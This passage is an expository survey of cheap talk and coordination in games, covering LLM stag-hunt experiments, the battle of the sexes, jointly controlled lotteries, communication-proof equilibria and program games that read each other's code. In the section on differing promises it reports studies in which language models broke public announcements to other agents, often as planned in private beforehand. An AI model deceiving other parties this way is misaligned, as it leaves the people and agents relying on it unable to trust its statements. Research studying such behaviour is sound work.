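In the stag hunt, each player got 5 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player got 0 and the defector got 3. To prefer cooperating, a player need only believe that the other will cooperate with probability above 1/3. But a player who plans to defect still gains if the other cooperates, getting 3 instead of 1, so by Aumann's reasoning a promise to cooperate should carry no information. Yet talk raised the share of rounds in which both cooperated from 55.9 to 82.5 per cent. The share in which only one cooperated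 fell from 29.6 to 13.3 per cent, and the share in which both defected fell from 14.6 to 4.2 per cent.

Nearly all of this improvement came from two of the four models, as the next table shows. Each cell gives the figure without talk, then the figure with talk.

| Model in the stag hunt | Changes of action | Cooperative choices | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% → 10% | 48% → 92% | 2.61 → 4.57 |
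| Granite 3.3 8B | 81% → 15% | 57% → 86% | 2.40 → 4.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17% → 12% | 91% → 92% | 4.40 → 4.55 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 25% → 25% | 87% → 86% | 4.12 → 4.14 |

Gemma and Falcon already cooperated most of the time, so talk could not increase cooperation much. In stag hunts that the prompt presented as a social or team situation, Gemma changed its action more often with talk than without it.

Without talk, 88 per cent of Qwen players in the stag hunt changed their action after every round, which no sensible strategy for the game explains. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the model may tend to avoid repeating its latest answer. Talk may therefore have disrupted this tendency more than it reduced uncertainty about what the partner would do.

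Two other facts make it hard to attribute the effect of talk to the promises themselves. Talk raised mutual cooperation from 42 to 72 per cent even in the prisoner's dilemma, where a promise to cooperate is not credible. The cooperative action was also labelled A in every game, so a growing preference for that letter would look like cooperation.

To test how much the content of messages mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games, changed only the latest message, and calculated how likely the model was to change its action. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered this likelihood by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. A few irrelevant sentences, such as "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7.4 points, but when the prompt attributed those sentences to the partner, they raised it by 8.2 points. Qwen's choices thus depended on both the content and the apparent sender,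 though some of the real message's effect came from the mere presence of extra text.

### When the public record is false

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) studied stag hunts with unreliable reports. It used seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, but each group contained only copies of one model. Players moved one after another and saw the public reports of those who had already moved, so the reports described past moves rather than promising future ones.

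In the main setting, the hunt succeeded if at least three of five players chose stag. The simulator secretly reversed some players' choices, both in the public record and in the move that counted. The hunt succeeded in 97 per cent of rounds when the simulator reversed the choices of one player in five, and in 12 per cent when it reversed those of four in five.

The models' own choices changed much less. When four players' choices were reversed, the original choices would have succeeded in 78 per cent of rounds. Most of the collapse came from the reversal itself, because if all five players choose stag, reversing four of those choices leaves only one.

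Players responded to the record. They were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all earlier reports were of stag than when none were. But every model was instructed to help the group reach the best equilibrium, which may have kept cooperation high. Each false report also came with a false move, so the experiment cannot show the effect of false reports alone.

### Talk that has to carry facts

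The messages so far only had to name an action, but those in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) also had to convey information. Two agents shared a stock of resources, and each had private projects, such as one that turned three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. Each agent could send up to five messages, and then both placed their orders at the same time. If together they ordered more of any resource than the stock contained, both got nothing.

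The researchers varied how much the agents' goals conflicted. In the most competitive setting, the best joint reward was half the total that the two could have earned if each had the stock to itself. In that setting, pairs reached the best joint outcome in 7.5 per cent of rounds without talk and 33.0 per cent with talk. With fully compatible goals, the rate rose from 39.7 per cent without talk to 70.2 per cent with talk.

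Even with compatible goals, the models fell short of the best outcome in three rounds out of ten. They could solve every problem alone when they had all the information, so their difficulty was in forming a joint plan and keeping to it. Some agents stuck to an early proposal, some split the resources equally when another division would have earned more, and some lost track of what they had agreed.

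The silent comparison paired each model only with itself, but the experiment with talk also paired Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash with one another. With compatible goals, these mixed pairs reached the best outcome in 71 per cent of rounds on average, compared with 70 per cent for same-model pairs. Under competition, the averages were 29 per cent for mixed pairs and 33 per cent for same-model pairs. Having different makers was therefore not a major obstacle in itself, and the particular partner mattered more. With compatible goals, Sonnet reached the best outcome in 91 per cent of rounds with GPT-5 mini and in 53 per cent with Qwen.

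Each game lasted four rounds, which gave the agents a chance to recover from mistakes. In one condition, the researchers erased one agent's memory after each round, which made that agent's situation closer to a single game. GPT-5 mini and Qwen then reached the best outcome 6 to 8 percentage points less often, while Sonnet reached it no less often.

### Does shared text supply the common language?

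Language models learn from large, overlapping collections of human writing, which is the obvious reason models that have never interacted can understand each other's messages. In Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment, the word "stag" made up 73 per cent of messages in cooperative rounds, although nobody had trained the four models together. Agents that develop private codes in self-play have no such shared vocabulary.

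But the prompt also named the game and called the actions "Hunt Stag" and "Hunt Hare", so a model only had to repeat part of an action's name. Some models first tried words such as "together" and "cooperate", which Madmoun and Lahlou found less effective because they did not name an action. The experiment therefore resembles a case where two companies have already agreed on a protocol's action names.

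A better test would give each model its own invented names for the actions and let the models work out by talking which names refer to the same action. Neither of the stag hunt experiments that mixed models from different makers did this.

Shared text may give language models common ways of reasoning as well as a common vocabulary. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 must match another player's choice of Alpha or Beta without communicating. The model looks for a focal point, an option that stands out to everybody, and picks Alpha because it comes first. Most of the tested models behaved similarly. Two such programs could meet at the north dock without communicating if that dock came first on the list each was given.

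However, the four models in Madmoun and Lahlou's silent game completely failed to coordinate, even though they had presumably been trained on much the same text about stag hunts. A shared understanding of what "stag" means isn't enough to predict whether the other models will take the risk of choosing it.

### The same words, different promises

Models that agree on what an announcement says can still disagree on how far it binds them. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three frontier models in six games of ten rounds, in groups that used a single model and in mixed groups. Each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted.

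Some models treated announcements as binding commitments and others treated them as cheap talk. This made payoffs differ from the first round, so the problem would also affect a game played only once.

A designer could not solve this problem by listing the honest models. Shi and colleagues found that the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90 per cent of broken announcements were already part of the models' private plans before they heard from the others.

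*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) comes closest to the case of two programs that meet once. It places frontier models in one-shot games with public announcements and checks, for every possible combination of announcements, who would benefit from each broken promise. The models readily broke promises when it served their own interests. This is less alarming in a common-interest game, where a player who expects the others to cooperate loses by defecting. Still, a listener should consider the speaker's incentives and not rely on its honesty.

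More freedom to talk does not always help, either. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) found that open conversation in English reduced cooperation in one-shot stag hunts between two copies of GPT-4o when one was told to be cooperative and the other selfish.

Models also communicate in different ways when they can message each other freely. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes a repeated game in which players could attack each other. GPT-5 sometimes proposed rules to prevent surprise attacks and sometimes openly explained why it would attack immediately. Gemini argued from the players' long-term payoffs. The proposed rules resemble the protocols in an earlier section, except that players must agree on them after they meet.

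### Newer models

The newest models named in these experiments with messages include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both older than GPT-6 Astra. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026) tests Astra on tasks that require cooperation. In one version of Yokai, a cooperative card game, the paper reports scores below 0.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna, about 2.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and more than 7.5 for GPT-6 Astra.

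All three models come from OpenAI, and the scores do not measure the effect of an announcement before play. The scores suggest that the ability to coordinate is improving quickly, so the failure rates of GPT-4o and the small open models are a poor guide to current systems. Better reasoning does not necessarily make promises more credible, though, because a more capable model may also be quicker to appreciate Aumann's objection.

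## What if the players prefer different equilibria?

Both players like the same outcome best in common-interest games such as the matching game, but they prefer different outcomes in the battle of the sexes. Farrell and Rabin describe a couple, Pat and Chris, who would rather spend the evening together than apart but disagree about where to go. In the table below, Pat's payoff comes first.

| Battle of the sexes | Chris: opera | Chris: fight |
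|---|---|---|
| Pat: opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Pat: fight | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Meeting at either place is an equilibrium, but neither is better for both players, so a program that looks for the Pareto-dominant equilibrium finds none. The illustrative protocol for common-interest games would then use its fallback, which sends Pat to the opera and Chris to the prize fight, giving each a payoff of 0.

The game has a third equilibrium, in which each player goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet only four times in nine, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, less than the 1 a player gets from meeting at the other's favourite. Crawford argues that, without talk, only this equilibrium could describe players who cannot tell their roles apart.

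### Announcing plans in rounds

Suppose both players announce a plan at the same time. If both say "opera", they have an agreement that neither wants to break. If Pat says "opera" and Chris says "fight", each announcement is credible by itself, but the players have no agreement. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two pedestrians who keep stepping the same way to let each other pass.

The players can try again, and in Farrell's model they randomise only if every round ends in a clash. Let v be the payoff each expects if the current round ends in a clash, and q the probability that the other player insists on their own favourite. Then:

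- insisting has an expected payoff of qv + 2(1 − q);
- conceding has an expected payoff of q + (1 − q)v.

In the symmetric equilibrium these are equal, so q = (2 − v)/(3 − 2v). With one round of talk, v is 2/3 and q is 4/5. Each player's expected payoff is then 14/15, which becomes the value of v for the first of two rounds, and so on.

| Rounds of talk | Chance that a player insists in the first round | Chance that they meet | Expected payoff for each |
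|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.4% | 0.667 |
| One | 80% | 62.2% | 0.933 |
| Two | 94.1% | 66.4% | 0.996 |
| Three | 99.6% | just under 66.7% | just under 1 |

Each extra round of talk helps less than the last because players who can still talk later have less reason to concede now. They concede only because a clash would hurt them. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, explains that if Farrell's rival firms fall back on randomising, they lose everything they could gain by entering the market.

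If each player gets a from their own favourite equilibrium and 1 from the other player's, the probability that they meet approaches 2/(1 + a) as the number of rounds grows. When a is 2, they meet less than two thirds of the time, however many rounds they have. The limit is about 95 per cent when a is 1.1, and reaches 100 per cent only when a is 1 and there is no conflict. Each player's expected payoff approaches 1, which a player can get by giving up and saying, in Farrell and Rabin's words, "You choose."

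People may do better than this because they reason to different depths. Crawford considers a population split equally between level-1 players, who choose their own favourite equilibrium, and level-2 players, who choose the other player's favourite. Pairs from this population coordinate half the time without talking. *Let's talk it over* applies level-k reasoning to Farrell's rounds of talk. Players are then likely to coordinate better than in Farrell's model unless their preferences are very close, but they still sometimes fail.

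Letting only one player speak prevents conflicting messages, and this worked best in the experiments by Cooper and colleagues. But each designer would want their own program to be the speaker.

### A coin that neither player controls

Players can leave the choice to chance without trusting anyone to toss a coin. In a jointly controlled lottery, two players each pick 0 or 1 at random and send their numbers at the same time. They go to the opera if the numbers are equal and to the fight if they aren't.

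Neither player can bias the result. Suppose Chris picks fairly but Pat sends 1 with some other probability s. The numbers match with probability s × 1/2 + (1 − s) × 1/2, which is 1/2 whatever s is. Choosing its own number at random therefore protects each program against a partner that cheats. The messages must be simultaneous, though, because a program that saw the other's number first could choose the outcome.

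The loser also has a reason to accept the result. If the numbers match, Chris gets 1 by going to the opera and 0 by going to the fight alone. Each player's expected payoff before the draw is 1.5, compared with less than 1 in Farrell's model.

The players can also use uneven odds. For example, each could name 0, 1 or 2 at random, and they would go to the fight if the sum is divisible by 3 and to the opera otherwise. The probability of the opera is then 2/3, and again neither player can change it alone.

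Farrell and Rabin mention a lottery of this kind but doubt that people would use it, since each person would more likely argue for their own favourite. A designer can write the lottery into a program, but both programs must interpret the numbers the same way. If one takes equal numbers to mean the opera and the other takes them to mean the fight, they will always choose different events.

### When preferences are private

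A program may not know which outcome the other prefers. Heller and Kuzmics (2021), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, give each player a type u between 0 and 1 that only that player knows. In the Pat and Chris example, a player of type u gets u if both go to the fight, 1 − u if both go to the opera, and 0 if they miss each other. Players with u above 1/2 prefer the fight, and the preference is stronger the further u is from 1/2. The players exchange messages and then act.

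This game has many equilibria, including babbling ones in which the players often miss each other. Heller and Kuzmics keep only those that are communication-proof. An equilibrium fails this test if, after some pair of messages, the players could talk again and move to another equilibrium that is at least as good for every type that might have sent those messages, and better for some. They prove that a strategy passes exactly when it has three properties:

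- The players never miscoordinate.
- They play the outcome they both prefer whenever there is one.
- Their messages reveal which outcome they prefer but not how strongly.

Under one such rule, each player names a preference, and both go to the opera unless both named the fight. Another uses a fair lottery when the preferences differ. The table shows the results of both rules in all four cases, with a player's favourite again worth 2 and the other outcome worth 1.

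| Pat prefers | Chris prefers | Opera unless both say "fight" | Lottery if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opera | Opera | Opera: 2, 2 | Opera: 2, 2 |
| Opera | Fight | Opera: 2, 1 | Either: 1.5 each on average |
| Fight | Opera | Opera: 1, 2 | Either: 1.5 each on average |
| Fight | Fight | Fight: 2, 2 | Fight: 2, 2 |

Under the opera rule, both players go to the opera if either says "opera", and to the fight if both say "fight". Players therefore never gain by lying about which they prefer. However, they can't convey how strongly they prefer it. If they always end up at the same event, a message can only change the odds of each event, so everyone who prefers the opera, even slightly, would send whichever message makes it most likely.

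Farrell's fallback shows why miscoordination fails the test. After a final clash, Pat and Chris expect 2/3 each from randomising, but a lottery would give them 1.5 each, so both would want to talk again. Farrell has them randomise anyway when the rounds run out, whereas Heller and Kuzmics assume that players never stop talking while they could still agree on something better for both.

Renegotiation can lower average payoffs, because the risk of a mismatch can make a claim about strong preferences credible. Heller and Kuzmics give an example with four equally likely types, two with strong preferences and two nearly indifferent. Every communication-proof equilibrium yields an average payoff of about 0.6. Another equilibrium yields about 0.627 by favouring players who report strong preferences. If two players report strong but opposite preferences, they randomise with probability 0.4 and then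 usually fail to coordinate, which deters nearly indifferent players from exaggerating. If players could renegotiate after such reports, this deterrent would disappear.

Still, no other rule could make some types better off without making others worse off, even if someone who knew both players' types enforced it. The rules also stay communication-proof whatever the players believe about each other's preferences, so designers don't need the estimates that Clifton wanted them to agree on.

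The players need to say very little. Heller and Kuzmics point out that firms in a 1997 series of US auctions for radio spectrum used the last digits of their bids to signal which regions they wanted. But in the experiment by Cabrales and colleagues, where preferences were also private, players earned more when only one could speak than when both could.

Designers still have to choose between rules that pass the test. If Pat's program uses the opera rule and Chris's goes to the fight unless both say "opera", they end up at different events whenever their preferences differ. The result assumes that each player's favourite action is the risk-dominant one. When it isn't, as in a stag hunt like Aumann's game, equilibria with miscoordination can also be communication-proof.

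### Doing better than a lottery

In some games, players can gain by not always playing an equilibrium of the original table. *Correlation through Language Games* (Blume, 2025) uses a version of Chicken in which both players get 4 if both give way and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 2. A jointly controlled lottery between the two equilibria in which only one player dares gives each player 3.5 on average, the most that both can get from public messages they fully understand.

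A trusted mediator could do better by telling each player what to do. Suppose the mediator picks "both give way", "only Pam dares" and "only Leo dares" with probability 1/3 each, and each player learns only their own instruction. Neither player then gains by disobeying. Economists call this a correlated equilibrium, and it gives each player an average payoff of 11/3, or about 3.67.

Blume shows that Pam and Leo can achieve the same result without a mediator if they sometimes fail to understand each other:

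1. Both send random messages that together decide who should dare.
2. Each player has a 1/3 chance of being unable to understand the other's message. Both know these odds, but neither knows whether the other has understood.
3. A player who understands follows the lottery, and one who does not gives way.

If the lottery assigns Pam to dare, Leo gives way whether or not he understands, so daring is best for her. If it assigns her to give way, Leo dares with probability 2/3, so giving way yields 8/3 and daring yields 5/3. If she doesn't understand, Leo gives way with probability 2/3, and both actions yield 10/3. The players therefore have no reason to depart from the plan, and both give way at once a third of the time.

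Designers would struggle to rely on this method. If Leo still believed that Pam misunderstood a third of the time, her designer could raise her average payoff from about 3.67 to 3.83 by secretly ensuring that she always understood. The method also cannot improve on the lottery in the battle of the sexes, because the lottery already achieves the highest total payoff in the table. Blume cites other work showing that two players with limited computing power can reach every correlated equilibrium by talking, and that approach may suit programs better.

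### Disagreement about what is fair

A fair lottery is an obvious compromise when the players' positions are mirror images. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, examine a game in which they are not. The players get 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 each if both choose S, and nothing if they mismatch. Three respectable principles give three different answers:

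| Principle | Both choose B: 4, 1 | Both choose S: 2, 2 | Fair lottery: 3, 1.5 on average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | B |
| Best for the worse-off player | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | S |
| Highest product | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | Lottery |

If one designer maximises the total and the other protects the worse-off player, one program chooses B, the other chooses S, and both players get nothing. This happens even though both principles treat the players impartially. How designers measure payoffs also matters. If player 2's payoffs were three times as large, S would have the highest total, but the lottery would still have the highest product.

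Stastny and colleagues studied this problem by training agents separately and then pairing them in repeated games. In games with a single cooperative outcome, the agents typically cooperated. In games like the one above, they did slightly worse with partners trained on the same principle than with partners they had trained with, and much worse with partners trained on a different principle.

Agents did better when they were more flexible. Each had a list of acceptable principles and switched to another on the list if its partner seemed to be following a different one. They failed to coordinate only if their lists had no principles in common. Two programs that play once can't learn from earlier rounds, but they could exchange such lists before acting.

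However, a program that accepts either principle can be exploited by one that accepts only its favourite, because the two will then use that favourite. The designers therefore face another battle of the sexes when they choose which principles to accept. Each has a reason to submit a short list, but if both do so, they may again get nothing.

### Programs that read each other's code

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) limits the damage from such clashes by letting programs read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants must agree on a time for a meeting. Slot 1 gives their principals payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. This can happen if each assistant insists on its own favourite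 because it expects the other to give way.

Each designer can wrap the original program in one that renegotiates:

1. It reads the other program and checks that it can renegotiate too.
2. It works out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. If they would clash, it looks up the replacement outcome that each program would accept, such as slot 3.
4. If both name the same replacement, it plays its part. Otherwise it does what the original program would have done.

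When both programs do this, neither principal can end up worse off than with the original programs, and both gain if the result is a meeting in slot 3 instead of no meeting. A change with this guarantee is called a safe Pareto improvement.

The designers must still choose the same replacement. DiGiovanni and colleagues make this easier by letting each program list a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's list. They prove that designers then have no reason to submit a program that leaves any player with less than that player's worst payoff in an efficient outcome, where no player can do better without another doing worse. In the meeting example, this guarantees each principal at least 1. The proof assumes that designers do not expect other programs to punish theirs for being willing to renegotiate, and that programs can agree on lotteries over outcomes. The designers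 also need a common rule for choosing among the outcomes that appear on both lists, but they have no conflict over which rule to use.

This requires more than cheap talk, because each program must be able to verify what the other will do. An assistant that switches to slot 3 because the other promised to do the same gets 0 if the other stays with slot 2. Reading the other program's code removes that risk, as long as the program runs the code it shows.

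Only this minimum is guaranteed. A designer who is confident enough that the other will give way may still hold out for 3 and refuse every compromise above 1. If both designers do this, their principals meet in slot 3 and get 1 each, although a lottery between the other two slots would have given each an average of 2.
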